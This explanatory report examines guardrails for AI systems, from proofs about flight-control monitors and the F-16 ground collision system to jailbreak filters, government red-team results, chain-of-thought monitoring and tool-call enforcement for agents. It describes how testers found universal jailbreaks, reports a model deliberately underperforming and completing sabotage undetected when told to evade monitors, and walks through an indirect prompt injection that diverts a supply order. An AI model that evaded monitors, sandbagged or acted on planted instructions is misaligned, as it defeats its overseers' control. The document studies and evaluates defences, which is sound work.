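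Finding *h* is the harder part. For a car on a straight road, it follows from school physics. For an aircraft with many interacting variables, Hobbs and colleagues call identifying a large enough safe set the key challenge, and the sets that engineers can compute are often much smaller than the true one. Instead of using a formula, engineers usually simulate the backup manoeuvre on board, many times a second, to check that it still works. The guardrail then depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which gets worse the further ahead it predicts.

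### What engineers have proved

Slagel and colleagues at NASA wrote their proofs in a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step. They first proved a general rule for Simplex systems. The designer has to show that the vehicle starts in a safe state, that the vehicle is still in a state the backup can handle whenever the monitor's condition fails, and that the backup keeps it safe from there. The system is then safe no matter what untrusted program it runs.

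They then applied the rule to three drone operations: following another drone at a distance, avoiding an oncoming aircraft, and staying inside a fixed area of airspace. For the task of following another drone, they could not complete the proof until they limited the time between checks to the time the drone needs to slow from its highest speed to its lowest. With speeds between 10 and 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², for instance, the monitor would have to check at least every two seconds. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this requirement, since a drone that is checked too rarely may still avoid a collision on most flights.

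However, these proofs do not treat the AI as a complete black box. In the examples on following and on airspace, they assume that the untrusted controller never exceeds a known speed, so something else has to enforce that limit. The proofs also simplify motion, for example by having the oncoming aircraft fly straight down the same line in the opposite direction. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

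A Simplex system normally needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, which can be difficult to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. There, the AI proposes one command, and an unverified planner extends it into a complete plan with a safe ending, such as aircraft flying in circles that do not cross. A decision module tests the plan against a model of the vehicle. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the test takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

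Mehmood and colleagues proved that this system always stays safe, whatever the AI and the planner do, if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided without the decision module, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

They also point out that safety alone is trivial to prove, because a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the theorem. They therefore proved a second result, about usefulness. The AI keeps control throughout if its commands always leave an escape and both the planner and the decision module are optimal, meaning that they never overlook a safe plan. Real planners will not meet that standard, and the safety theorem does not show whether the guarded system can do its job, so a buyer also needs measurements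 of how often the guardrail interrupts the AI.

### From a proof to an airworthy aircraft

Proving a theorem about a model is not enough to show that an aircraft is fit to fly. The US military judges airworthiness partly by the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which was written on the assumption that engineers can verify the control software directly. Direct verification is impractical for a neural network, so *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural controller behind an active set invariance filter could meet the criteria anyway.

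In the two sections they analysed, they found two criteria that the usual methods could not easily satisfy. One requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function. For both, they wrote an assurance argument that relies on every command from the network passing through the filter, which lets out only commands that respect the safety constraints. The argument needs evidence for each assumption. This evidence includes peer review and official approval of the constraints, comparison of the vehicle model with more detailed simulations, limits on disturbances such as wind, and known delays in the control loop.

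The study maps an abstract design onto a handbook, and no authority certified an aircraft based on that work. Its argument also covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. A filter that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary and away from other aircraft does not stop the network from attacking the wrong building inside that boundary. Reviewers can still use the study to decide which evidence to ask for, and most of that evidence concerns the filter and the vehicle, which people understand far better than the network.

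Engineers still have to prove that this arrangement works. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, a proposal for small civil aircraft, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) say that the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the standard for the most dangerous failure they guard against. In the simplest version of their scheme, the backup is the pilot. Engineers then have to show that the pilot could recover the aircraft at the moment the autopilot fails, or provide another backup, such as a parachute.

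Several proven guardrails on one vehicle can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at once, and the turn that prevents one may cause the other. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe a NASA design with a separate monitor for each danger and a component that gives priority to the danger with the worst consequences. This keeps each monitor simple enough to verify, but as Hobbs and colleagues note, the aircraft may break the airspace limit while avoiding the ground. Proving each guardrail separately therefore does not prove that the aircraft will respect all the limits together.

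### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected US F-16s since 2014. It combines GPS with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

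The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

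The same priorities limit the system's protection. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on, and the pilot can turn it off. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reported that Taiwan had not yet fitted Auto GCAS to its fleet. It also reported that a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and would not work if that computer had failed.

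The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page with the most recent official count, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch has said the system saved at least that many, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

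These results are impressive, and in cases like the one over Arizona there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. But they count only successes. Neither the laboratory nor the company reports with them how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway, or how many pull-ups were unnecessary. With eleven saves, a single failure would lower the success rate from 100% to about 92%. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes describes what the system should be able to do, and a count of saves cannot confirm it.

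To count the failures, an investigator would first have to establish which of the crashed aircraft carried Auto GCAS. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this type in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun installing the system, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Before the system entered service, a test programme had flown about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to the magazine. Its article *Fruits of Labor* reported that in 2016 the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in service.

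The record also comes from human pilots, who rarely fly a working aircraft towards the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act. An AI trained to win dogfights might fly at the edge of the safe set all the time if that gave it an advantage, and would then depend on the guardrail far more often. Small errors in the terrain map or the aircraft model that a human pilot might never encounter could then matter.

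### Flights with an AI in control

The best-known flights of this kind used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first put machine-learning agents in control of it in December 2022, and in 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and could switch the AI off. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. It also said the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

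That is encouraging but weak evidence about how safe any one agent is. The software changed so much that the 21 flights did not all test the same system. They also relied on a trained pilot in the cockpit as a backup, which an uncrewed combat aircraft would not have. But the rapid changes strengthen the case for runtime assurance, because a proof that treats the AI as a black box remains valid when developers replace the AI.

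Shield AI, a company that sells AI pilots for military aircraft, is developing an automatic backup of this sort. It published its own account, *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), in December 2025. In June 2025, its ground collision software flew on a small Cessna and issued "Pull Up" alerts about simulated terrain. In August, the company's AI steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the software intervened to prevent the impact. A November test on another light aircraft added other air traffic, including a case with traffic on one side and terrain ahead.

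These tests support an existence claim, because they show that the software can work. The post does not report how many attempts were made, how many failed or how often the software intervened unnecessarily, so it supports no performance claim. Simulated terrain is a sensible start because a failure does not destroy the aircraft, but it leaves the map and the height measurement largely untested, and the proof depends on both.

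### Rules that no equation defines

All these guardrails enforce rules about measurable quantities. "Do not hit the wall" is a rule about distance and speed, and physics relates both to the commands a controller can send. For a rule like "Do not misidentify a civilian", an engineer has almost no such quantities or physical laws to use.

No sensor measures whether somebody is a civilian. A camera records shapes and movement, but a person's legal status can depend on what they are doing and why. The monitor would therefore need a classifier to decide who is a civilian, and that classifier could make the same mistakes as the AI it is supposed to check. Engineers could prove that the weapon never fires when the monitor's classifier labels the target a civilian, but the proof would not cover civilians whom the classifier mislabels, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

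Misidentification also has no safety margin that shrinks as the error approaches. A vehicle gets closer to a wall by predictable amounts, so a monitor can calculate when it is about to become unable to avoid the wall. But a shadow can change a classifier's answer from "civilian" to "combatant" between one image and the next. The barrier condition requires a quantity whose rate of change can be calculated from the command, and nobody knows how to define one for misidentification.

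The backup is less of a problem because holding fire always satisfies this rule. But holding fire may still be unsafe, for instance if the target is a missile about to hit a crowded ship. Once a weapon is in flight, the backup is available only while the weapon can still turn away.

Designers can sometimes replace the rule with a stricter one that sensors can check. For example, they could block a ship's defences from firing at anything moving slower than twice the speed of sound. That would exclude people, cars and airliners without any judgement about who is a civilian, as long as the radar measures speed correctly. But the ship could not defend itself against slow drones, and the rule would not cover where the debris falls.

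The same distinction applies to the conditions of use that OpenAI wants humans to decide. Runtime assurance can keep an aircraft within a set area by using a map boundary and a backup that turns it around, and a clock can enforce a time limit. Restricting the type of target depends on recognizing the target, so any guarantee can be no better than the classifier's miss rate allows.

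## How well do filters on language models catch prohibited use?

Rules about meaning depend on classifiers. AI companies have spent several years measuring the mistakes classifiers make in chatbot filters, mainly on requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. The best filters now stop almost everything that paid testers try and cost little to run, but skilled attackers who keep trying for hours still get past them.

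Most of the tests involve jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most of the harmful questions in a field, so an attacker does not need a new method for each one.

### What a filter reads

An input filter checks the user's message and can block it before the model answers, but it has to predict from the message what the answer would contain. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, after each small batch of tokens (words or parts of words), and can stop it partway. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the question, because an instruction like "heat it gently for an hour" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked how to make.

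The language models that serve as filters are usually smaller than the model they guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. Staff write a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. They use it to generate many artificial examples, from which the filter learns to tell the two kinds apart. They also add a lot of harmless text so the filter does not treat every mention of chemistry as a threat. When a new danger appears, staff can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

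An activation monitor looks inside the model instead. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The simplest monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from conversations labelled harmful or harmless. A higher *z* means the conversation is more likely to be harmful.

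A probe has to classify an answer before it is complete, although its training labels describe whole conversations. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. They also weighted the training toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Harmful answers often open harmlessly, and without this weighting the probe would have learned to flag such openings.

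The main advantage of a probe is that it adds little computation, because it reads activations the model computes anyway. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate filter. However, only whoever runs the model can read its activations, and each new model needs a newly trained probe.

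### Choosing the threshold

All of these monitors produce a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. The table below uses invented rates to show what might happen at different thresholds if 10 out of a million requests were prohibited. At the middle setting, the filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Threshold | Prohibited requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
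|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 99% | 3% | 9.9 | 30,000 | 0.03% |

Even the middle setting, which seems accurate, produces more than 500 false alarms for every prohibited request it catches. Per million requests, lowering the threshold from there catches less than half an additional prohibited request and adds 25,000 false alarms.

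The harm from false flags depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only withholds the answer, one legitimate request in 200 fails, which a consumer service might tolerate. If a security officer has to spend five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the officer will read for over 400 hours to find nine or ten real cases, and will probably stop expecting to find any. A flag from such a filter is also very weak evidence against the person who triggered it.

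A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 50 false alarms and nine true ones remain, so roughly 15% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's 2025 system had an input filter and an output filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, it raised computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it less practical to deploy. Their later testing also found two kinds of attack that could get past it.

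The 2026 successor uses a cascade. A probe monitors every conversation, and when its score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation as well. About 5.5% of traffic passed the threshold. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Since the probe's first flag does not trigger a refusal, Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive without annoying users.

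Anthropic tested four versions of the system by offering bounties to people who could get past them. The attackers had to find one method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an answer from a model with no safeguards. Anthropic called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

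| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

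The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. If the first system in the table added 23% to computing costs, as the 2025 system did, the final one adds less than 1%.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large difference between the two attacks suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

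These are the strongest published results for a filter of this kind, but five vulnerabilities per million attempts is the rate at which attackers found working methods, not the share of prohibited requests the filter misses. The attempts include all the failures before a working method was found, and anyone who has found one can reuse it. The counts are also small. At the first system's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties during the testing. The final system is therefore probably harder to get past than the first, but the test does not show by how much.

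A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks gives a figure closer to a miss rate. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer of the model. A determined person would presumably do better, because the recorded attacks were not adapted to the new defence.

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% must also have come from something other than the new design, such as the choice of threshold, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for the comparison.

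No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the third system. The most important qualification is in a footnote, which says that experts outside the bounty programme did find one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that it said could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A failure to find a jailbreak therefore shows only that the people who tried did not find one with the tools they had.

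### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which missed 5.2% of harmful test prompts, was tested very differently. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year attacking Anthropic's models in a secure environment. It then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated the test prompts, and the agency checked the labels. Anthropic wrote that they repeated the cycle several times to improve the result.

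The miss rate is based on only about 220 harmful prompts. If these had been a random sample of real requests, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 9%.

However, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic both trained and tested the classifier with synthetic prompts based on the agency's list, so the prompts were not a random sample. The test therefore shows that the classifier learned the signs on the list. It does not show whether a real weapons programme would display those signs, and the agency may be the only organisation that can answer that question. The agency also wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company, so the list presumably omits any signs too secret to share.

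The bounty hunters in the other test tried to disguise their requests, but nobody reported trying that in this one. The nuclear figures therefore measure how well the classifier recognises plain requests and provide very little evidence of how it copes with an adversary. Anthropic also ran the classifier on only part of its traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

### What government testers found

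AISI has the most experience of testing companies' safeguards from outside. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break a company's rules. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

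The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply in at least one field, biological weapons. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method, and AISI expected that a novice would need far longer. That may well be enough to stop an amateur acting alone, but a foreign intelligence service can easily assign an expert to the task for a day.

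The protection is also narrow, because companies build some filters for only one subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), describes a system that took about five hours to defeat on biological weapons and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Smarter models were not much better at resisting attacks either. In data from a public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

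In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. So the only independent result is for the version before the update.

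OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. It added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, and in September 2026 it reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these tests leave out the classifiers that run in the public product, so they measure only refusals by the model itself. The full system should therefore do better than 91.5%, but this figure doesn't show how much the filters add. The prompts were also designed to beat earlier models, so the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks larger than it would on ordinary attacks.

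The protection a refusal rate implies also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI's system card includes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Filters can also limit the number of attempts if the operator suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger them.

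### Can any set of rules be complete?

So far, the evidence against perfect filters is that people keep getting past existing ones. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can be secure against every harmful prompt.

The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. It goes roughly like this:

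1. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because a prohibited prompt is still prohibited after someone adds a harmless sentence to it.
2. For any number *n*, there are only finitely many computer programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many prohibited prompts, it is true that every program that prints the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose the guardrails could prove this about some prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found one that worked, and print that prompt.
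4. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. If *n* is large enough, the search program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails cannot prove any such statement.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. However, what the guardrails cannot prove is a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt is a finite rule, and no harmful prompt gets past it. Such a filter would be useless, but the proof does not require filters to let legitimate requests through.

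Vassilev gives a second proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt and so have a finite number of possible prompts. In one of its two cases, the guardrails fail to prove a statement that is false, which is not a weakness. He is more convincing about real systems when he makes the practical point that there are too many possible prompts to test with all the resources on Earth.

His informal argument about language is also better than the theorem. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the text may not show which. A finite set of rules would have to cover endless variations of this problem, so there is good reason to expect mistakes, though this isn't a proof.

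Two papers from November 2026 come closer to the result Vassilev wants. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, an exact filter exists only when the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a text belongs to the set. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so software can enforce it perfectly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a program. Except in trivial cases, no such guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones, and no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

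These results rule out a filter that never misses a prohibited request and never refuses a legitimate one, on rules that no program can decide. They still allow a filter that misses nothing but refuses a lot of legitimate work. They also give no error rate, so they are equally compatible with a filter that fails half the time and one that fails once in a billion. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective. Of the five claims, the theorems can refute an impossibility claim that depends on a filter, but performance and rate claims still have to be tested by measurement.

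Vassilev sensibly concludes that defenders who keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules can make an attacker's job harder, because his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. NIST described this as a move from a "one and done" approach to continuous monitoring, testing and updating, according to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*. AISI's results support the advice better than the proof does, since the better-defended systems were those whose developers had kept working on them.

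However, continuous updating makes the evidence harder to interpret. Each update changes the filter slightly, so a miss rate measured in March may not hold in June. A buyer who relies on a miss rate needs to know which version of the filter was tested and what the company retests after each update.

### Why military users are different

Cunningham and colleagues set many of their thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Military analysts may routinely need to ask about missile fuel or nerve agents, which few members of the public have a good reason to do.

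For example, suppose a filter wrongly flags 20% of legitimate conversations about weapons and 0.03% of other legitimate conversations. On a public service where one conversation in 1,000 is about weapons, it flags 0.05% of legitimate traffic, the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system. In a unit where half of conversations are about weapons, the same filter flags 10%.

Units are unlikely to tolerate a filter that often blocks legitimate requests. The agency could raise the threshold, but the filter would then miss more prohibited requests. It could have the filter retrained on military work, which would then require new tests, or exempt certain users, which would leave their accounts unprotected. After any of these changes, the miss rate measured on the public product would no longer apply.

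Some evidence suggests that filters would flag specialists' legitimate requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. News from the Middle East, which intelligence analysts routinely discuss, set off Anthropic's nuclear classifier. AISI also suggests that misuse is easier to filter when the subject has few legitimate uses, but most of the subjects that filters guard against have many legitimate uses in a defence ministry.

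The text alone often does not show whether a use is prohibited. An official checking whether a country is secretly enriching uranium may ask the same question as an engineer working for that country. They differ in identity and authority, which access controls can check much more reliably than a classifier can.

The published tests are also limited to help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They don't cover powering autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bans. In Davies' example, the same system took hours to break on one subject and minutes on another, which is a good reason not to assume that test results for a biological weapons filter apply to a filter for autonomous weapons.

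The military has some advantages over a public service. Its users have security clearances, and a classified network keeps out anonymous attackers with unlimited accounts, so prohibited requests may be rarer. But rarer prohibited requests would make an even larger share of the alarms false, and a foreign intelligence service that recruited an insider would have a strong incentive to prepare the attack elsewhere first.

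### Reading the model's reasoning

The filters above mainly look for misuse by a user. A model can also break rules that its user wanted it to follow, and warning signs may appear before it acts. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and flag, for example, a plan to get around a restriction.

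Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works if the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Forkast reported that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

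OpenAI stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sometimes evade a monitor, but not that it does so in normal use. OpenAI also said that it had found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

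Some of the evidence for that improvement could also be a sign of the problem. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have become better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. To find out which, testers would have to judge the model's actions without relying on what it wrote about them.

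## How far can an AI agent's actions be limited while it works?

An AI agent can affect the outside world only through its tools, and software can check each tool call before carrying it out. A call is usually easier to judge than a piece of text because it names an action, a target and often an amount, which a program can compare with a written rule. This makes strict limits possible, but they work only if the agent has no other way to act. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that boundaries they relied on had not held.

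### Limits set before the agent starts

Suppose a supply officer uses a logistics agent on a closed military network. The officer tells it what a depot needs, and the agent looks up stock, reads messages from the depots and orders transfers. Engineers can remove many dangers before the agent starts work. They can give it narrow credentials, which give access only to what the job requires, so it can read stock lists but not personnel files. They can limit it to three tools, for looking up stock, ordering transfers and messaging depots. They can also isolate its computer so it connects only to the stock database and the message server.

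These limits still work when someone deceives the agent, since it can't leak a personnel file it has no access to. They also simplify later checks. Koch argues that runtime filtering usually can't make an agent safe if it starts with broad access to tools, and that a rule about approved suppliers is far easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools.

Deciding what the job requires gets harder as the number of tools grows. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents, including Progent, which adjusts the agent's permissions as it works. With a larger set of tools, accurate permissions were hard to assign, and agents guarded by Progent completed far fewer tasks.

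Narrowing an agent's access also does not control what happens to information the agent is allowed to read. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a further problem that requires restrictions to stay attached to the data while the agent processes it.

### One request at the enforcement point

The officer writes, "Send Depot North the water pumps it asked for." The agent reads the depot's latest message, finds the number and proposes a transfer. The proposal goes to an enforcement point, a small program that holds the only key the ordering system accepts, so the agent can't place an order without it. The program can allow the order, send it to a second officer for review, or deny it:

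| Proposed order | What the program finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pumps to Depot North | The officer named the destination, and the amount is below the agent's limit of 50 | Allow |
| 80 pumps to Depot North | The officer named the destination, but the amount is above the limit | Send for review |
| 40 pumps to Depot West | The destination came from the depot's message, not from the officer | Deny |

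Depot West is a real depot, so a list of permitted destinations would let the last order through. But the agent took that destination from a line in the message, and somebody may have planted the line to divert the pumps. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives a single stream of text and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from everything else in it. The program therefore accepts the number of pumps from the message but a destination only from the officer.

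Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose rules of this kind in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. A language model drafts a short-lived permission, called a lease, for a single operation. A fixed program then checks that every part of the lease comes from a permitted source and that the lease gives the agent no more than the user authorised. A lease to order one transfer would expire as soon as the agent used it. An attacker who controls the drafting model can only propose leases, because the fixed program still decides whether to grant them.

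Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and the program accepted no unsafe action. When they removed the distinction between sources, it accepted 94% of the events it should have denied, so most of the protection came from knowing where each piece of information originated. They have not yet tested the design against live attackers who adapt to it or measured how much it slows an agent down.

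The rule will sometimes block a legitimate change. If a flood has forced Depot North to move its stores to Depot West, the message is true, and blocking the change will delay the pumps. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) accepts that some decisions still need a person or a model, and argues that good design limits what they see and what they may choose. The program could ask the officer whether the pumps should go to Depot West, without repeating the message that suggested it. Officers may not answer such questions carefully, but that is a separate problem.

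### Which rules software can enforce

Koch's rubric for sorting rules has six criteria. The table applies them to a rule about network traffic and to the law-of-war rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

| Criterion | "Do not send data outside this network" | "Act proportionately" |
|---|---|---|
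| When a guardrail must act | Before the data leaves | Before the attack |
| What software can observe in advance | The address of each connection | Little, since civilian harm and military advantage are both estimates |
| How clear the rule is | An address is either inside or outside | "Excessive" has no agreed measure |
| How much judgement it needs | Very little | A great deal |
| Whether anyone can undo a mistake | No | No |
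| What evidence remains | A log of attempts and blocks | Facts that reviewers may judge differently |

Both rules concern irreversible harm, so a guardrail that acted in time would be valuable for either. Software can check an address against a list, but it has no reliable way to weigh the military value of a bridge against the lives of the people near it. Koch lists proportionality among the requirements that nobody can safely turn into a fixed rule without greatly simplifying them.

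A commander could replace proportionality with a numerical limit, such as a ban on any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. Software could enforce that ban if someone supplied the casualty estimate. But it would allow a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy an empty truck, which would very likely be disproportionate. The ban therefore fails one of Koch's tests for a control, which is whether it preserves the meaning of the original goal.

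The network rule has gaps too. It doesn't stop the agent from sending a secret document to the wrong person on the same network, and it works only if every connection passes through the enforcement point. The rubric identifies rules that engineers could enforce, but it doesn't show that they have enforced them. Koch offers the rubric as a design method and has not tested it on a working system.

### Combining several checks

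*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract, a written policy that ties what an agent may do next to the evidence available at that moment. The contract sorts proposed actions into those it allows, those that require review and those it denies. It also sets mandatory gates. For example, the agent's information must be fresh, the software doing the work must be approved for that task, and a qualified reviewer must be available in time if the action needs review. An action goes ahead only if it passes every applicable gate, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

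Under such a contract, a day-old stock list might fail the freshness gate, and the logistics agent would have to fetch a new one. If an order for 80 pumps needed a second officer's approval and no officer was available, the order would wait or stop. An approval would cover only the version the officer saw, so it would lapse if the agent changed the order afterwards.

Some systems add up risk scores instead, and refuse an action if

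*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ ≥ *τ*

where each *m* is a risk estimate between 0 and 1, each *w* is the weight given to that risk, and *τ* is the threshold. Zabolotnii found an example in a software vendor's documentation with a threshold of 0.6 and a weight of 0.45 for messages that ask for login details. If the system is 85% sure that a message does so, and sees no other risk, the score is 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.38, and the message gets through. Complete certainty would raise the score only to 0.45.

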